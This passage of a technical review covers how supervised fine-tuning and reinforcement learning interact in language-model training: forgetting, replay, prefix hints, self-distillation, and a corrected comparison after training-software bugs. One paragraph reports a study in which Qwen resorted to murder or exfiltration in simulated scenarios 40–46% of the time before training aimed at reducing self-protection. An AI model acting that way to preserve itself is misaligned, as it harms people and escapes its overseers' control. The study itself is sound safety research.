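Accuracy on the changed rule peaked early in SFT and then declined, while accuracy on the training rule kept rising. RL then recovered three quarters of Llama's loss on the changed rule and all of Qwen's, but lowered accuracy on the training rule somewhat. (The paper puts Llama's recovery at 85%, which its scores don't support.) The reported percentages all fit a test of 234 hands. On a test that size, Qwen would have lost and regained six hands, while Llama would have lost about twenty and regained fifteen, so Llama's recovery is more convincing.

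Jin and colleagues report that RL can no longer restore the lost accuracy once SFT has gone on for too long and the model has overfitted badly. They describe this limit as a marked change in the model's internal representations. They also report that RL recovered more when the SFT model was better. A developer can't easily tell in advance where the limit lies but, as a precaution, can track accuracy on a test with slightly changed rules during SFT and stop when it begins to fall.

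The researchers also looked for the damage in the weights. A weight matrix can be broken down into a set of directions, each with a strength. Fine-tuning rotated the directions but hardly changed the strengths. Restoring the original directions for the strongest fifth of them, or for the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70% to 80% of the accuracy on the changed rule without any RL.

RL can repair much worse damage when it trains on the damaged task itself. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on faulty solutions to grade-school problems. They copied six kinds of mistake that the model makes, such as using the wrong operation or leaving out a step, and varied the share of faulty solutions from 10% to 100%. The model's pass@2 was 43.6% after SFT on correct solutions, but averaged only 13.8% when every solution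 was faulty. GRPO then raised pass@2 to around 60% at every level of corruption, the same level it reached when applied after SFT on correct solutions.

In the worst of the 360 corrupted versions, the model got almost no test questions right after SFT. But after GRPO, every version scored within two points of the uncorrupted one. The RL stage was long, at 40,000 steps, so very rare successes had time to accumulate.

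SFT still helped in these experiments, but the mathematics in its examples contributed little. GRPO without any SFT reached only 35%. After SFT on eight three-line examples, all with wrong sums, GRPO reached 69%, which was better than after SFT on thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model the layout of an answer, which RL needed to get started. The small model and short problems favoured this result, because the arithmetic was already partly within the model's reach.

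These results suggest that a model in an interleaved run can retain its mastery of questions that stay in the training set. The card game experiment gives some reason to hope the same is true of closely related tasks. Neither experiment tested unrelated abilities.

### Four tasks in a row

*ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a longer sequence of tasks, closer to how companies build general assistants: mathematics, then answering questions with a search tool, then customer service for online shops, and finally following precise instructions. The mathematics and instruction stages used only RL. The search and shop stages began with SFT, to teach the model how to call the tools, and continued with RL. The table shows one test for each task.

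| After training on | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Search | Shop service | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Shop service | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

The shop stage erased almost all of the model's gains in mathematics and search. The search stage, which combined SFT and RL in the same way, had barely affected its mathematics performance. Forgetting therefore depended heavily on the task as well as the method. SFT moved the weights further than RL, typically three to seven times as far.

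The last stage included no search training, yet it restored more than half of the search performance the model had lost. The model must therefore have kept much of what it needed for search during the shop stage. A benchmark score can fall a long way even when the model still has much of the underlying ability, which helps explain how RL can restore performance so easily.

RL can also cause forgetting. Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the original model on instructions alone, using only RL. It scored zero on AIME 2026, while the original model scored 6.5% (31 correct answers in 480 attempts), so chance can't explain the drop. The same copy improved from 65 to 80 on a version of MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, so it had not become less capable overall. It may have stopped writing the long solutions that competition problems need, since the instruction reward did not encourage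 them. A small change on the new task can be enough to remove a habit that an old task depends on. This result is the clearest exception to the idea that training on a model's own text keeps old abilities safe.

Wang and colleagues also looked at where in a text the changes occur. They took answers the model wrote after the mathematics stage and checked whether later versions would still predict the same next token. The later versions nearly always did so where the mathematics model's confidence had been high, and almost all the differences were at the few positions where it had been low. This complicates the case for MIFO's token selection, which concentrates SFT on uncertain positions and protects confident ones, because the confident positions may not need much protection.

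### Mixing old data back in

The oldest remedy for forgetting is to keep training on some of the old material. OpenAI did this in 2022 with InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RL on human preferences. RL had lowered the model's scores on several public language benchmarks, so OpenAI added a term to each RL update that raised the probability of text from pre-training. This made the drops in score smaller, and it worked better than strengthening the KL penalty.

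More recent work shows that it matters when such replay happens and who wrote the replayed text. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 answers by Anthropic's Claude that express a philosophy of impermanence, to make the model less inclined to protect its own interests. They measured the new behaviour by how often the model resorted to murder or exfiltration in simulated scenarios, and the old abilities with GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. For replay, they used about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated, everyday requests.

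| Training | GPQA | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| New behaviour only | 48% | 2–3% |
| New behaviour, then replay | 71% | 41% |
| New behaviour and replay mixed from the start | 69% | 4% |

Replay restored the science score both when it was mixed in from the start and when it was added afterwards. The new behaviour survived when replay was mixed in from the start, but almost completely disappeared when replay was added afterwards. The run with later replay came from an earlier series of experiments, so the exact figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference in misbehaviour is too large for that to matter much.

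Replay worked only when Qwen had written the answers. When a different Claude model answered the same requests, the science score was 39% in a single run. Smaller models showed a similar pattern. SFT lowered their science score more when another company's model had written the reasoning in the training data than when the student had written it. Reasoning by a larger Qwen model did about as little harm as the student's own. This agrees with what Shenfeld and colleagues found about text close to the model's own distribution. Part of the damage was superficial, because the fine-tuned models often failed to give a final answer, but they did worse even on the questions they finished.

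Wang and colleagues compared several ways of restoring the abilities their model had lost by the end of the four stages.

| Remedy | Mathematics | Search | Shop service | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| SFT on specialists' answers | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Averaging the four versions | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
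| Separate add-on weights for each task | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

SFT on specialists' answers is a form of late replay. The researchers trained a specialist for each task, collected its successful answers, and fine-tuned the final model on all four sets. Mathematics and search recovered well, but the most recently learned skill fell by 31 points, even though the mixture included examples of it. Distillation did much less harm. Like SFT, it gives the model a target for every token, but the model trains on answers it wrote itself. The version of the model from the relevant earlier stage supplies the target probabilities.

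Wang and colleagues got the best overall result by keeping the RL updates for each task separate. After a round of SFT on all the tasks, they used RL to train a small set of additional weights for each one, and a router chooses which set to use. This avoids most of the conflict between tasks, but the system has to recognise which task it has been given.

In all these replay experiments, the old and new data come from different tasks. An interleaved run can also replay data from the same task, because GRPO constantly produces correct answers to questions the model has mastered. A developer could add some of these answers to every SFT batch, so that the model also trains on what already worked while it learns from the teacher's solutions. The version of ReLIFT that trained on easier questions did worse than RL alone, but that isn't evidence against this idea, because its solutions to those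 questions came from DeepSeek-R1 and not from the model itself.

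## Can hard tasks be brought within reach without a separate imitation step?

A trainer can make a hard problem easier until RL has something to learn from, instead of giving the model a whole solution to copy. Suppose a problem takes ten correct steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Its pass rate is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts include a success. If the trainer puts the first seven correct steps in the prompt, the model only has to get the last three right. The pass rate rises to 12.5%, and about two thirds of groups contain both successes and failures.

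This method needs only a pass-or-fail reward, unlike the partial credit that Sun and colleagues used for programs. But the model must eventually take the first seven steps by itself, and RL on the last three doesn't train them directly. One remedy is to work backwards, supplying fewer steps as the model improves. Once RL has raised the last three steps to 95% each, the trainer can supply only four steps and still get a pass rate of 11%. After RL raises the next three to 95% as well, supplying one step gives a pass rate of 9%. After three more, the model solves the whole problem over 30% of the time. Other methods rely on the model transferring what it learns to the full problem, or add a loss that makes the supplied steps more likely.

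### Starting from the model's own successes

PrefixRL relies on transfer. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 1,000 mathematics problems that their Llama-3.1-8B model had failed 512 times each. They kept sampling from the same model until it had solved every problem once. They then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, which gave 3,000 problems with a partial solution attached. They ran RL on these and the 1,000 originals, and computed the gradient only on the tokens that the model generated during RL, not on the partial solutions.

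PrefixRL therefore keeps using each rare success throughout the training run. Experience replay would also reuse it, but would train on the same text repeatedly, while PrefixRL generates new continuations each time, both right and wrong.

Training only on the prefixed problems also improved the model on the original problems, an effect the researchers call back-generalization. The improvement began near the prefix lengths used in training and spread to shorter ones. When the training prefixes were very long, the improvement took longer to reach the original problems, but it was measurable after 800 steps.

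The model learned more than how to repeat the prefix. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model at first used it in almost 90% of its continuations. During RL, the model used that theorem steadily less and turned more often to an approach based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in under 2% of continuations. Its answers to the original problem changed in the same way.

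Transfer seems to depend on how closely the supplied text relates to what the model has to write. Setlur and colleagues put one hard problem and its solution in the prompt and ran RL on a second problem that can be solved with the same strategy. Pass@4 reached 63% on the second problem and 60% on the first, which the model had only seen in the prompt. Without the first problem and its solution in the prompt, RL on the second problem reached 18%. Pairs of unrelated problems showed no such benefit.

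In the main comparison, PrefixRL needed half as much compute as SFT on the stored solutions followed by RL to reach the same training reward, even counting the initial search. Its final accuracy on the original training problems was about 45 points higher with Llama and 30 points higher with Qwen3-4B. On AIME 2025, Llama's pass@1 rose from 38.2 to 61.3. Pass@32 on the training problems kept rising with PrefixRL but levelled off with the other methods, so the improvement at 32 samples was more than sharpening.

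The SFT in that comparison used only about 1,000 solutions, one per problem. It made the model's entropy collapse, and Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding this would take a much larger set. We therefore can't infer from the twofold speed-up how PrefixRL compares with SFT on tens of thousands of DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The Llama model had also already been through SFT on long worked solutions, because the researchers wanted a model that could reason at length. PrefixRL removed the need to imitate solutions to the hard problems, but the model had still learned its style of reasoning by imitation.

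The paper proves that any model that maximises the combined objective, which includes the prefixed problems, also maximises the ordinary RL objective. The proof assumes that every stored solution is correct and that some model of the type being trained would write all of them with certainty. Such a model scores perfectly with and without prefixes, so it maximises both parts of the objective at once.

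A second theorem limits how far the trained model can fall short of the best possible average reward:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)-J(\bar\pi_T)\le O\left(\sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{T|\mathcal F|}{\delta}}\right)$$

Here $J$ is the average reward without prefixes, $\bar\pi_T$ is the model after $T$ updates, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\mu$ is the model that would write the stored solutions, and $N$ is the number of rollouts per update. $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate functions for estimating future reward, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. The researchers also construct a worst case in which the number of rollouts needed grows exponentially with solution length for ordinary RL, but only polynomially for PrefixRL.

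They argue that the divergence in the first term is small, about $\log R$ if each solution took at most $R$ attempts to find, or 6.9 for 1,000 attempts. That figure applies when $\mu$ is the starting model restricted to its correct answers, but the theorem assumes that $\mu$ writes one fixed text per problem. The divergence is then $-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$, which is about 1,000 for a 10,000-token solution with an average token probability of 0.9. The theorem also covers an algorithm with a separate estimate of future reward, which the experiments didn't use, and it doesn't explain back-generalization.

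### Hints that shrink

*UFT* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025) gives the model a hint, which is the opening of a solution written by a person, and also trains the model to write that opening itself. Hints are at most five sentences long and get shorter as training goes on. The trainer sets a hint's length by including each possible sentence with probability $p$, which falls along a cosine curve from 0.95 to 0.05 over the first 300 of 500 training steps, and the last 200 steps use no hints. An earlier method, R³, drew hint lengths uniformly at random throughout training, so the model kept practising with help that it wouldn't have in use.

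For a hint of $l$ steps, UFT maximises

$$\mathcal J_{\text{UFT}}=\mathbb E\left[\mathcal J_{\text{RL}}-\beta\sum_{t>l}D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\sum_{t\le l}\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})\right]$$

where $\mathcal J_{\text{RL}}$ is the RL objective for the part after the hint. The last term is SFT on the hint. If the hint is the whole solution, the objective reduces to SFT, and with no hint it is ordinary RL. UFT therefore has no separate imitation stage, but it still imitates.

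Its theorem describes problem-solving as a walk down a tree with $B$ choices at each of $H$ steps. If only one complete path is correct, any RL algorithm needs at least $B^H/4$ complete attempts in the worst case to reach a pass@1 of 50%. With hints, the number is of order

$$\frac{B\,H^5(\log B)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between a correct answer and the best wrong one. The cost grows polynomially with the length of the solution instead of exponentially.

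The proof needs strong assumptions. It assumes that every point in the tree has its own adjustable parameters, unlike in a neural network, and that the hint comes from an optimal solution, with all lengths from zero to the whole solution equally likely. It also assumes that the algorithm tries every choice at each point it visits and that $\beta$ is very small. With uniformly distributed hint lengths and almost no imitation, this setup is closer to R³ than to the version of UFT used in the experiments. The bound also improves as $\beta$ approaches zero, so the theorem supports using hints but not the likelihood term.

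The theorem also describes how the number of attempts grows with the number of steps, not how much training is realistic. For ten steps with two choices each, the lower bound without hints is 256 attempts. With $\Delta=0.9$ and a model that starts with no preferences, the formal version of the theorem gives an upper bound of about $3\times10^{11}$ attempts with hints. This upper bound falls below the lower bound without hints only at about 50 steps. A pre-trained model also starts with useful preferences, so its task is easier than the worst case.

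In the experiments, the benefit depended on the model. The scores below average nine tests over three training sets.

| Model | RL | SFT, then RL | R³ | UFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.3 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.1 | 11.7 | 18.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.2 | 17.3 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Hints helped most where RL alone rarely found a correct answer. The largest Qwen model already found enough correct answers on its own and did slightly better without hints. On the larger Llama model, hints without the likelihood term worked better than UFT.

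### Reinforcing a borrowed beginning

Prefix-RFT, a different method from PrefixRL, treats the supplied steps as part of a rollout. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces one rollout in each group with a hybrid, in which the model continues from part of R1's solution. The whole hybrid gets one advantage, so RL reinforces the borrowed beginning along with the continuation if the hybrid scores above its group's average, and makes both less likely if it scores below, even when the beginning is correct.

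Two restrictions keep R1's text from dominating training. The update uses only the 20% of prefix tokens where the model's entropy is highest, and the prefixes get shorter on average over time. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prefix-RFT averaged 51.8 on mathematics, compared with 45.5 for RL, 47.8 for ReLIFT and 44.2 for UFT. It also raised pass@2048 by 6.67 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which is only two questions on each.

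When Prefix-RFT used the prefixes only as guidance, without training on them, its score fell to about the level of plain RL. PrefixRL never trains on its prefixes and still works. The difference may come from how the rollouts are grouped. In PrefixRL, every rollout in a group starts from the same prefix, so the advantages compare one continuation with another. In Prefix-RFT, a rollout with a prefix is compared with rollouts without one, so its advantage mostly reflects the value of the prefix, and removing the prefix from the update discards that information. Another possible explanation is that PrefixRL trained only on hard problems, three quarters of them with prefixes. Neither paper tests these explanations.

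Imitation kept an advantage on the hardest training problems. Huang and colleagues picked out 256 problems that an RL run had struggled with. A model trained with SFT solved 85% of them within sixteen attempts, and an RL model solved 14%. Prefix-RFT scored between the two. Since all the models had trained on these problems, SFT's lead may partly be memorisation.

FEST shows how few demonstrations a model may need. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026) chose 128 demonstrations at random from the usual 46,000 and ran RL on the remaining problems with only their final answers. The demonstrations are used in a loss, not in the prompts. This loss has the same form as the one DYPO adds to GRPO, with the demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own rollout as the less preferred one. Its gradient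 shrinks as the model comes to favour the demonstration, which limits overfitting to such a small set.

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the best version of FEST averaged 42.4, against 39.8 for RL alone. SFT on the same 128 demonstrations, with a fading weight but no comparison with the model's own answers, averaged 39.9. Other random sets of 128 demonstrations gave averages between 41.2 and 41.7. The model saw solutions to fewer than 0.3% of its training problems, so most of the gain must come from habits that carry over between problems. ReLIFT's targeted demonstrations provide a different benefit.

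Yan and colleagues got their plain RL score by raising the learning rate fivefold from the value in earlier work. Huang's group had reported 30.0 for RL and 41.1 for Prefix-RFT with the same model, training problems and benchmarks. Against Yan's better-tuned RL run, Prefix-RFT's lead shrinks from eleven points to about one, and its version with only 450 demonstrations, at 37.6, falls behind. The two groups may have tested their models differently, but much of the apparent benefit of prefixes on this model could come from a badly chosen learning rate in the earlier RL run.

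### Correcting the model's own answers

On-policy distillation avoids the need for a successful rollout in another way. The student writes an answer, a teacher model computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Generalized Knowledge Distillation, a 2024 method, works this way to reduce the mismatch between training and use, as *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains. The loss is

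$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t}),\ \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $D$ measures the difference between two distributions, and $c$ is any extra information that only the teacher sees. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so a group of eight failures still produces a useful gradient.

In the counting problem from the discussion of token weights, the student gives a probability of 0.01 to turning to the opposite cases. Suppose the teacher gives that turn 0.6 and a direct count 0.4. The push on the turn's logit is 0.59 if $D$ is the KL divergence from teacher to student, but only 0.05 if $D$ is the divergence from student to teacher. Either way, the student learns about the turn without ever having sampled it, which RL can't do.

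In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but with a demonstration in its prompt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called SDFT, which trains the student to behave as if it had seen the demonstration. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right software tool for 42% of requests without a demonstration and for 100% with one. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a fine-tuned copy did (a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26).

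| New task | Score before | After SFT | After SDFT | General abilities after SFT | General abilities after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

The original model scored 65.5 on the general tests, so SDFT preserved almost all of its general performance. When the researchers taught one model all three skills in turn, SDFT also kept the earlier skills, while SFT lost each one once training on the next began. The model learned new facts through SDFT as well. On questions about natural disasters that happened after its original training data ended, accuracy rose from zero to 89%, compared with 80% for SFT.

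SDFT took about four times as long to train as SFT. Its performance also depends on how well the model can use an example. On chemistry, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3B model, but beat it by four points with a 7B model and by seven with a 14B one.

A larger comparison, *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It covers 1,200 self-distillation runs on two models and five tasks. SFT usually taught the new task best but caused more forgetting, and most versions of self-distillation preserved more general ability than SFT at the same level of learning. Two of the tasks, including arithmetic in base nine, contradicted what the models knew. On these, students learned much more from answers written by the teacher than from their own, with almost no extra forgetting. This is probably because the teacher can give little useful feedback once a student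 has started a calculation in base ten.

Self-distillation can also cause more forgetting than RL. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, using either GRPO or SDPO, a form of self-distillation whose teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt. After the mathematics stage, the SDPO model scored 56.4 in mathematics and the GRPO model scored 44.7. By the end, the SDPO model's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4, and its tool-use score was 9.9, compared with 48.9 for the original model. The GRPO model finished above the original in every category. When the SDPO teacher moved 5% of the way toward the student after each update, the model collapsed during the sequence of tasks.

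This limits the explanation that training on a model's own text prevents forgetting, since SDPO also trains on such text. The teacher corrects every token, so the student learns its quirks along with its knowledge. A teacher that is updated to follow the student then passes those quirks on again. The best speed for updating the teacher varied between tasks in both Zuin's and Wang's experiments, which may explain some of the disagreement with SDFT.

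A teacher that is given the solution can also train a student to reconsider its reasoning too rarely. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, applied self-distillation to five models that reason at length before answering. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell in all five, by between 0.8 and 6.4 points. Having the solution makes it unnecessary to write "wait" and reconsider, so the teacher gave such words lower scores and the students used them less. An 8B teacher raised a 1.7B student's accuracy from 37.2% to 39.2% when it did not have the solution, but lowered it to 35.0% when it did.

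Giving the self-teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it a full solution. This fits the theory in *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), which links retention to hints sparse enough to change the model in only a few places.

### Outside solutions without outside text

These methods separate two things that SFT combines, information from outside the model and a loss that copies outside text.

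| Method | What it needs from outside | Does it train on outside text? |
|---|---|---|
| PrefixRL with its own solutions | Final answers to check against | No |
| PrefixRL with another model's solutions | One solution per hard problem | No |
| UFT | A solution to each problem | Yes, the hint |
| Prefix-RFT | Solutions to some or all problems | Yes, a fifth of each prefix |
| FEST | 128 solutions | Yes |
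| On-policy distillation | A stronger model | No, only the teacher's probabilities |
| SDFT | A demonstration for each question | No |

SDFT is the best evidence that a new task doesn't require the SFT loss, because it taught facts on which the model had scored zero. PrefixRL provides similar evidence for reasoning. When Setlur and colleagues gave Llama prefixes from Qwen's solutions, the prefixes worked about as well as those from Llama's own solutions, and Llama was never trained on Qwen's text.

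Training without outside solutions is harder. PrefixRL worked without them only because the model could eventually solve every problem. When a model almost never solves a problem, it needs a demonstration, a stronger teacher or a more informative reward.

An interleaved run that has a demonstration for a question the model failed could therefore use it as a prefix or show it to a self-teacher instead of taking an SFT step. SFT remains more promising when the demonstration calls for a way of working that the model would hardly ever start on its own. For example, Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to use SDFT to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step.

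## Does interleaving beat supervised fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning afterwards?

Interleaving is more complicated than the sequential pipeline, so it is only worth using if it scores higher, or matches the pipeline's score with fewer demonstrations or less compute. The first papers on mixed-policy methods reported that it did. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues found that software bugs had lowered the SFT scores in many of those comparisons.

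### The original claim

Ma and colleagues compared ReLIFT with two sequential baselines on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The first ran SFT for three passes over all 46,000 demonstrations, then RL for 300 steps on about 49,000 other questions. The second ran SFT on only 8,640 demonstrations, the same number ReLIFT used, then RL on the full training set.

| Method | Mathematics (five tests) | MMLU-Pro | Average of all six | Demonstrations | Hours on eight GPUs |
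|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 49.9 | 44.4 | 49.0 | 46,000 | 8 |
| RL | 47.0 | 46.3 | 46.9 | 0 | 40 |
| SFT, then RL (all demonstrations) | 51.3 | 47.6 | 50.7 | 46,000 | 57 |
| SFT, then RL (fewer demonstrations) | 51.2 | 48.9 | 50.8 | 8,640 | 63.5 |
| LUFFY | 50.6 | 52.6 | 50.9 | 46,000 | 73 |
| ReLIFT | 52.3 | 53.9 | 52.6 | 8,640 | 52 |

ReLIFT led the sequential baselines by just under two points, and about half of that lead came from MMLU-Pro. Its lead on mathematics was about one point, and one of the baselines did slightly better than ReLIFT on three of the five tests. With one run per method, a difference that small could be due to chance.

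The evidence for interleaving looked stronger outside mathematics. ReLIFT averaged 59.5 across MMLU-Pro and two science tests, ARC-Challenge and GPQA-Diamond, while the two sequential baselines averaged 49.6 and 51.9. ReLIFT also took less time to train than either baseline.

One row of the preprint's results table looks wrong. It covers a baseline that adds an SFT loss to every RL update, with seven rollouts and one demonstration per question. Its average answer lengths on all six tests match the SFT model's to the token, and three of its six accuracies are also the same. Two different models would almost never match so closely. The row also gives an overall average length of 5,508 tokens, although its six lengths average 5,533. Somebody probably copied figures from the SFT row, so the baseline's score of 48.6 is unreliable. The rows for the sequential baselines don't have this problem.

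### Two bugs in the SFT software

A batch of long demonstrations often doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, and adds the gradients together before updating the model. Developers can save more memory by moving the optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, from the GPU to the CPU.

DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, had a bug in this arrangement from September 2024. It copied only the first micro-batch's gradient to the main processor. If a batch of 64 demonstrations ran as eight micro-batches of eight, 56 of the 64 had no effect on the model. Over three passes through 46,000 demonstrations, the model would then learn from only about 17,000 of the 138,000 examples it processed. The bug was easy to miss because training ran without an error message and the loss still fell.

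The other bug affected how the software averaged the loss. SFT should give every demonstration token in a batch the same weight. Several frameworks instead averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged those averages. If one small batch has 100 tokens and another has 900, each token in the first counts nine times as much as each token in the second. Developers took this code from pre-training, where every small batch has the same number of tokens and the two calculations give the same result.

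To measure each bug's effect, Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs one at a time in OpenRLHF, the framework the LUFFY group had used for SFT. They then compared the results with SFT in verl, a separate framework that doesn't use DeepSpeed. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro, with three training runs for each row.

| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
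| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

The optimizer bug caused nearly all of the drop in score. The averaging bug lowered the score by less than a point, which is within the variation between runs, although fixing it made the training loss steadier. The repaired OpenRLHF's results closely match verl's, which is good evidence that the repairs were correct. DeepSpeed has since adopted the optimizer fix.

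The mixed-policy methods were trained in verl, which did not have the optimizer bug, so the bug lowered only the SFT scores they were compared with. For ReLIFT, the evidence that the SFT baseline was affected is circumstantial, because LLaMA-Factory can have both bugs but Ma's configuration is unpublished. Ma's SFT model averaged 49.0 on the same six tests, within a point of the faulty OpenRLHF model and five points below the repaired one, which is about what one would expect if the run had the optimizer bug.

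Training settings, as well as bugs, can weaken a baseline. The SRFT paper trained its SFT baseline with a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size that the LUFFY and ReLIFT groups used. When Limozin and colleagues ran SFT in working software, the model averaged 48.3 with the SRFT paper's settings and 53.8 with the usual ones. SRFT averages 55.9 on the same tests, so the usual settings shrink its lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1.

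### The corrected comparison

Limozin and colleagues then ran the full sequential pipeline, with SFT on the 46,000 demonstrations followed by 500 steps of GRPO. They retrained LUFFY and ReLIFT and took the other mixed-policy scores from the original papers. All methods in the table used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the same training questions.

| Method | Mathematics (six tests) | Science and general knowledge (three tests) |
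|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SRFT, as published | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT, as published | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT, as published | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY, as published | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, retrained | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT, retrained | 48.8 | 56.2 |

The sequential pipeline beat the best mixed-policy method, SRFT, by 3.8 points on mathematics. SFT alone outscored both retrained methods and Prefix-RFT. The pipeline's mathematics average had a standard deviation of 0.3 over three complete runs, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

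The conclusion doesn't depend on how well Limozin and colleagues reproduced LUFFY and ReLIFT, whose retrained versions scored lower than the methods' developers had reported. On the five mathematics tests for which Ma and colleagues published scores, ReLIFT averages 52.3 by their figures, compared with 54.6 for the corrected SFT model and 59.6 for the full pipeline.

The results on science and general knowledge are closer. ReLIFT's published average of 59.5 is almost the same as the pipeline's 59.9, so the lead of eight to ten points in the original comparison has disappeared. SRFT still beat the pipeline by 2.6 points and led on all three tests. Most of its lead comes from GPQA-Diamond, where it scored 46.4 and the pipeline scored 40.6. That gap is about a dozen of the test's 198 questions, and SRFT's score was not checked with repeated runs, so its advantage may be real but the evidence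 is weak.

On GPQA-Diamond, SFT alone scored 24.6, no better than guessing on a test with four options. Adding RL raised the score to 40.6, although the RL training used only mathematics. The original model was already close to chance, at 26.4 in the experiments by Ma and colleagues, and RL without SFT raised it to 40.1. The gain therefore seems to come from RL and not from the demonstrations.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the sequential pipeline's lead was much larger. SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7 on five mathematics tests, and SFT alone averaged 33.9. The best mixed-policy method, HPT, averaged 21.5, and the others averaged between 14.4 and 17.0. The published scores for HPT, SRFT and Prefix-RFT come from runs with a simpler prompt, because earlier researchers had found that Llama couldn't follow the full one. Llama could follow the full prompt after a sound SFT stage.

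The original ReLIFT experiments on Llama had another weakness. Ma and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens, and their SFT model's answers averaged 1,922, so the limit must have cut many off before they reached a result. ReLIFT's average of 17.3 on six tests beat 13.2 for SFT and 14.6 for RL. But Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model, which Ma and colleagues also tested, scored 20.5. None of their training methods had worked well on Llama, so we can't learn much about the best order of training by comparing them.

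### The cost of the sequential pipeline

The corrected pipeline doesn't need a long RL stage. Limozin and colleagues cut RL from 500 steps to 50 and raised its learning rate fivefold, and the average mathematics score fell by only 1.4 points. They estimate that training this short version takes $3.63\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $6.65\times10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.76\times10^{19}$ for ReLIFT. SFT takes little compute because the model doesn't generate rollouts.

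The timings from Ma and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their first sequential baseline took 57 hours, including about 8 for SFT, so each of the 300 RL steps took around ten minutes. At that speed, SFT followed by 50 steps of RL would take about 16 hours, less than a third of ReLIFT's 52.

Neither estimate includes the resources needed to obtain demonstrations. The corrected pipeline used all 46,000, and ReLIFT used about 8,640. This difference hardly matters when a stronger model has already solved the questions, but it could matter more than the GPU time if human experts have to write the solutions. Ma's second baseline addressed this case by giving the sequential pipeline only 8,640 demonstrations, but it probably used the same faulty software, and Limozin and colleagues didn't repeat it. The claim that ReLIFT needs fewer demonstrations has therefore not been tested fairly.

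### Why did SFT first work better?

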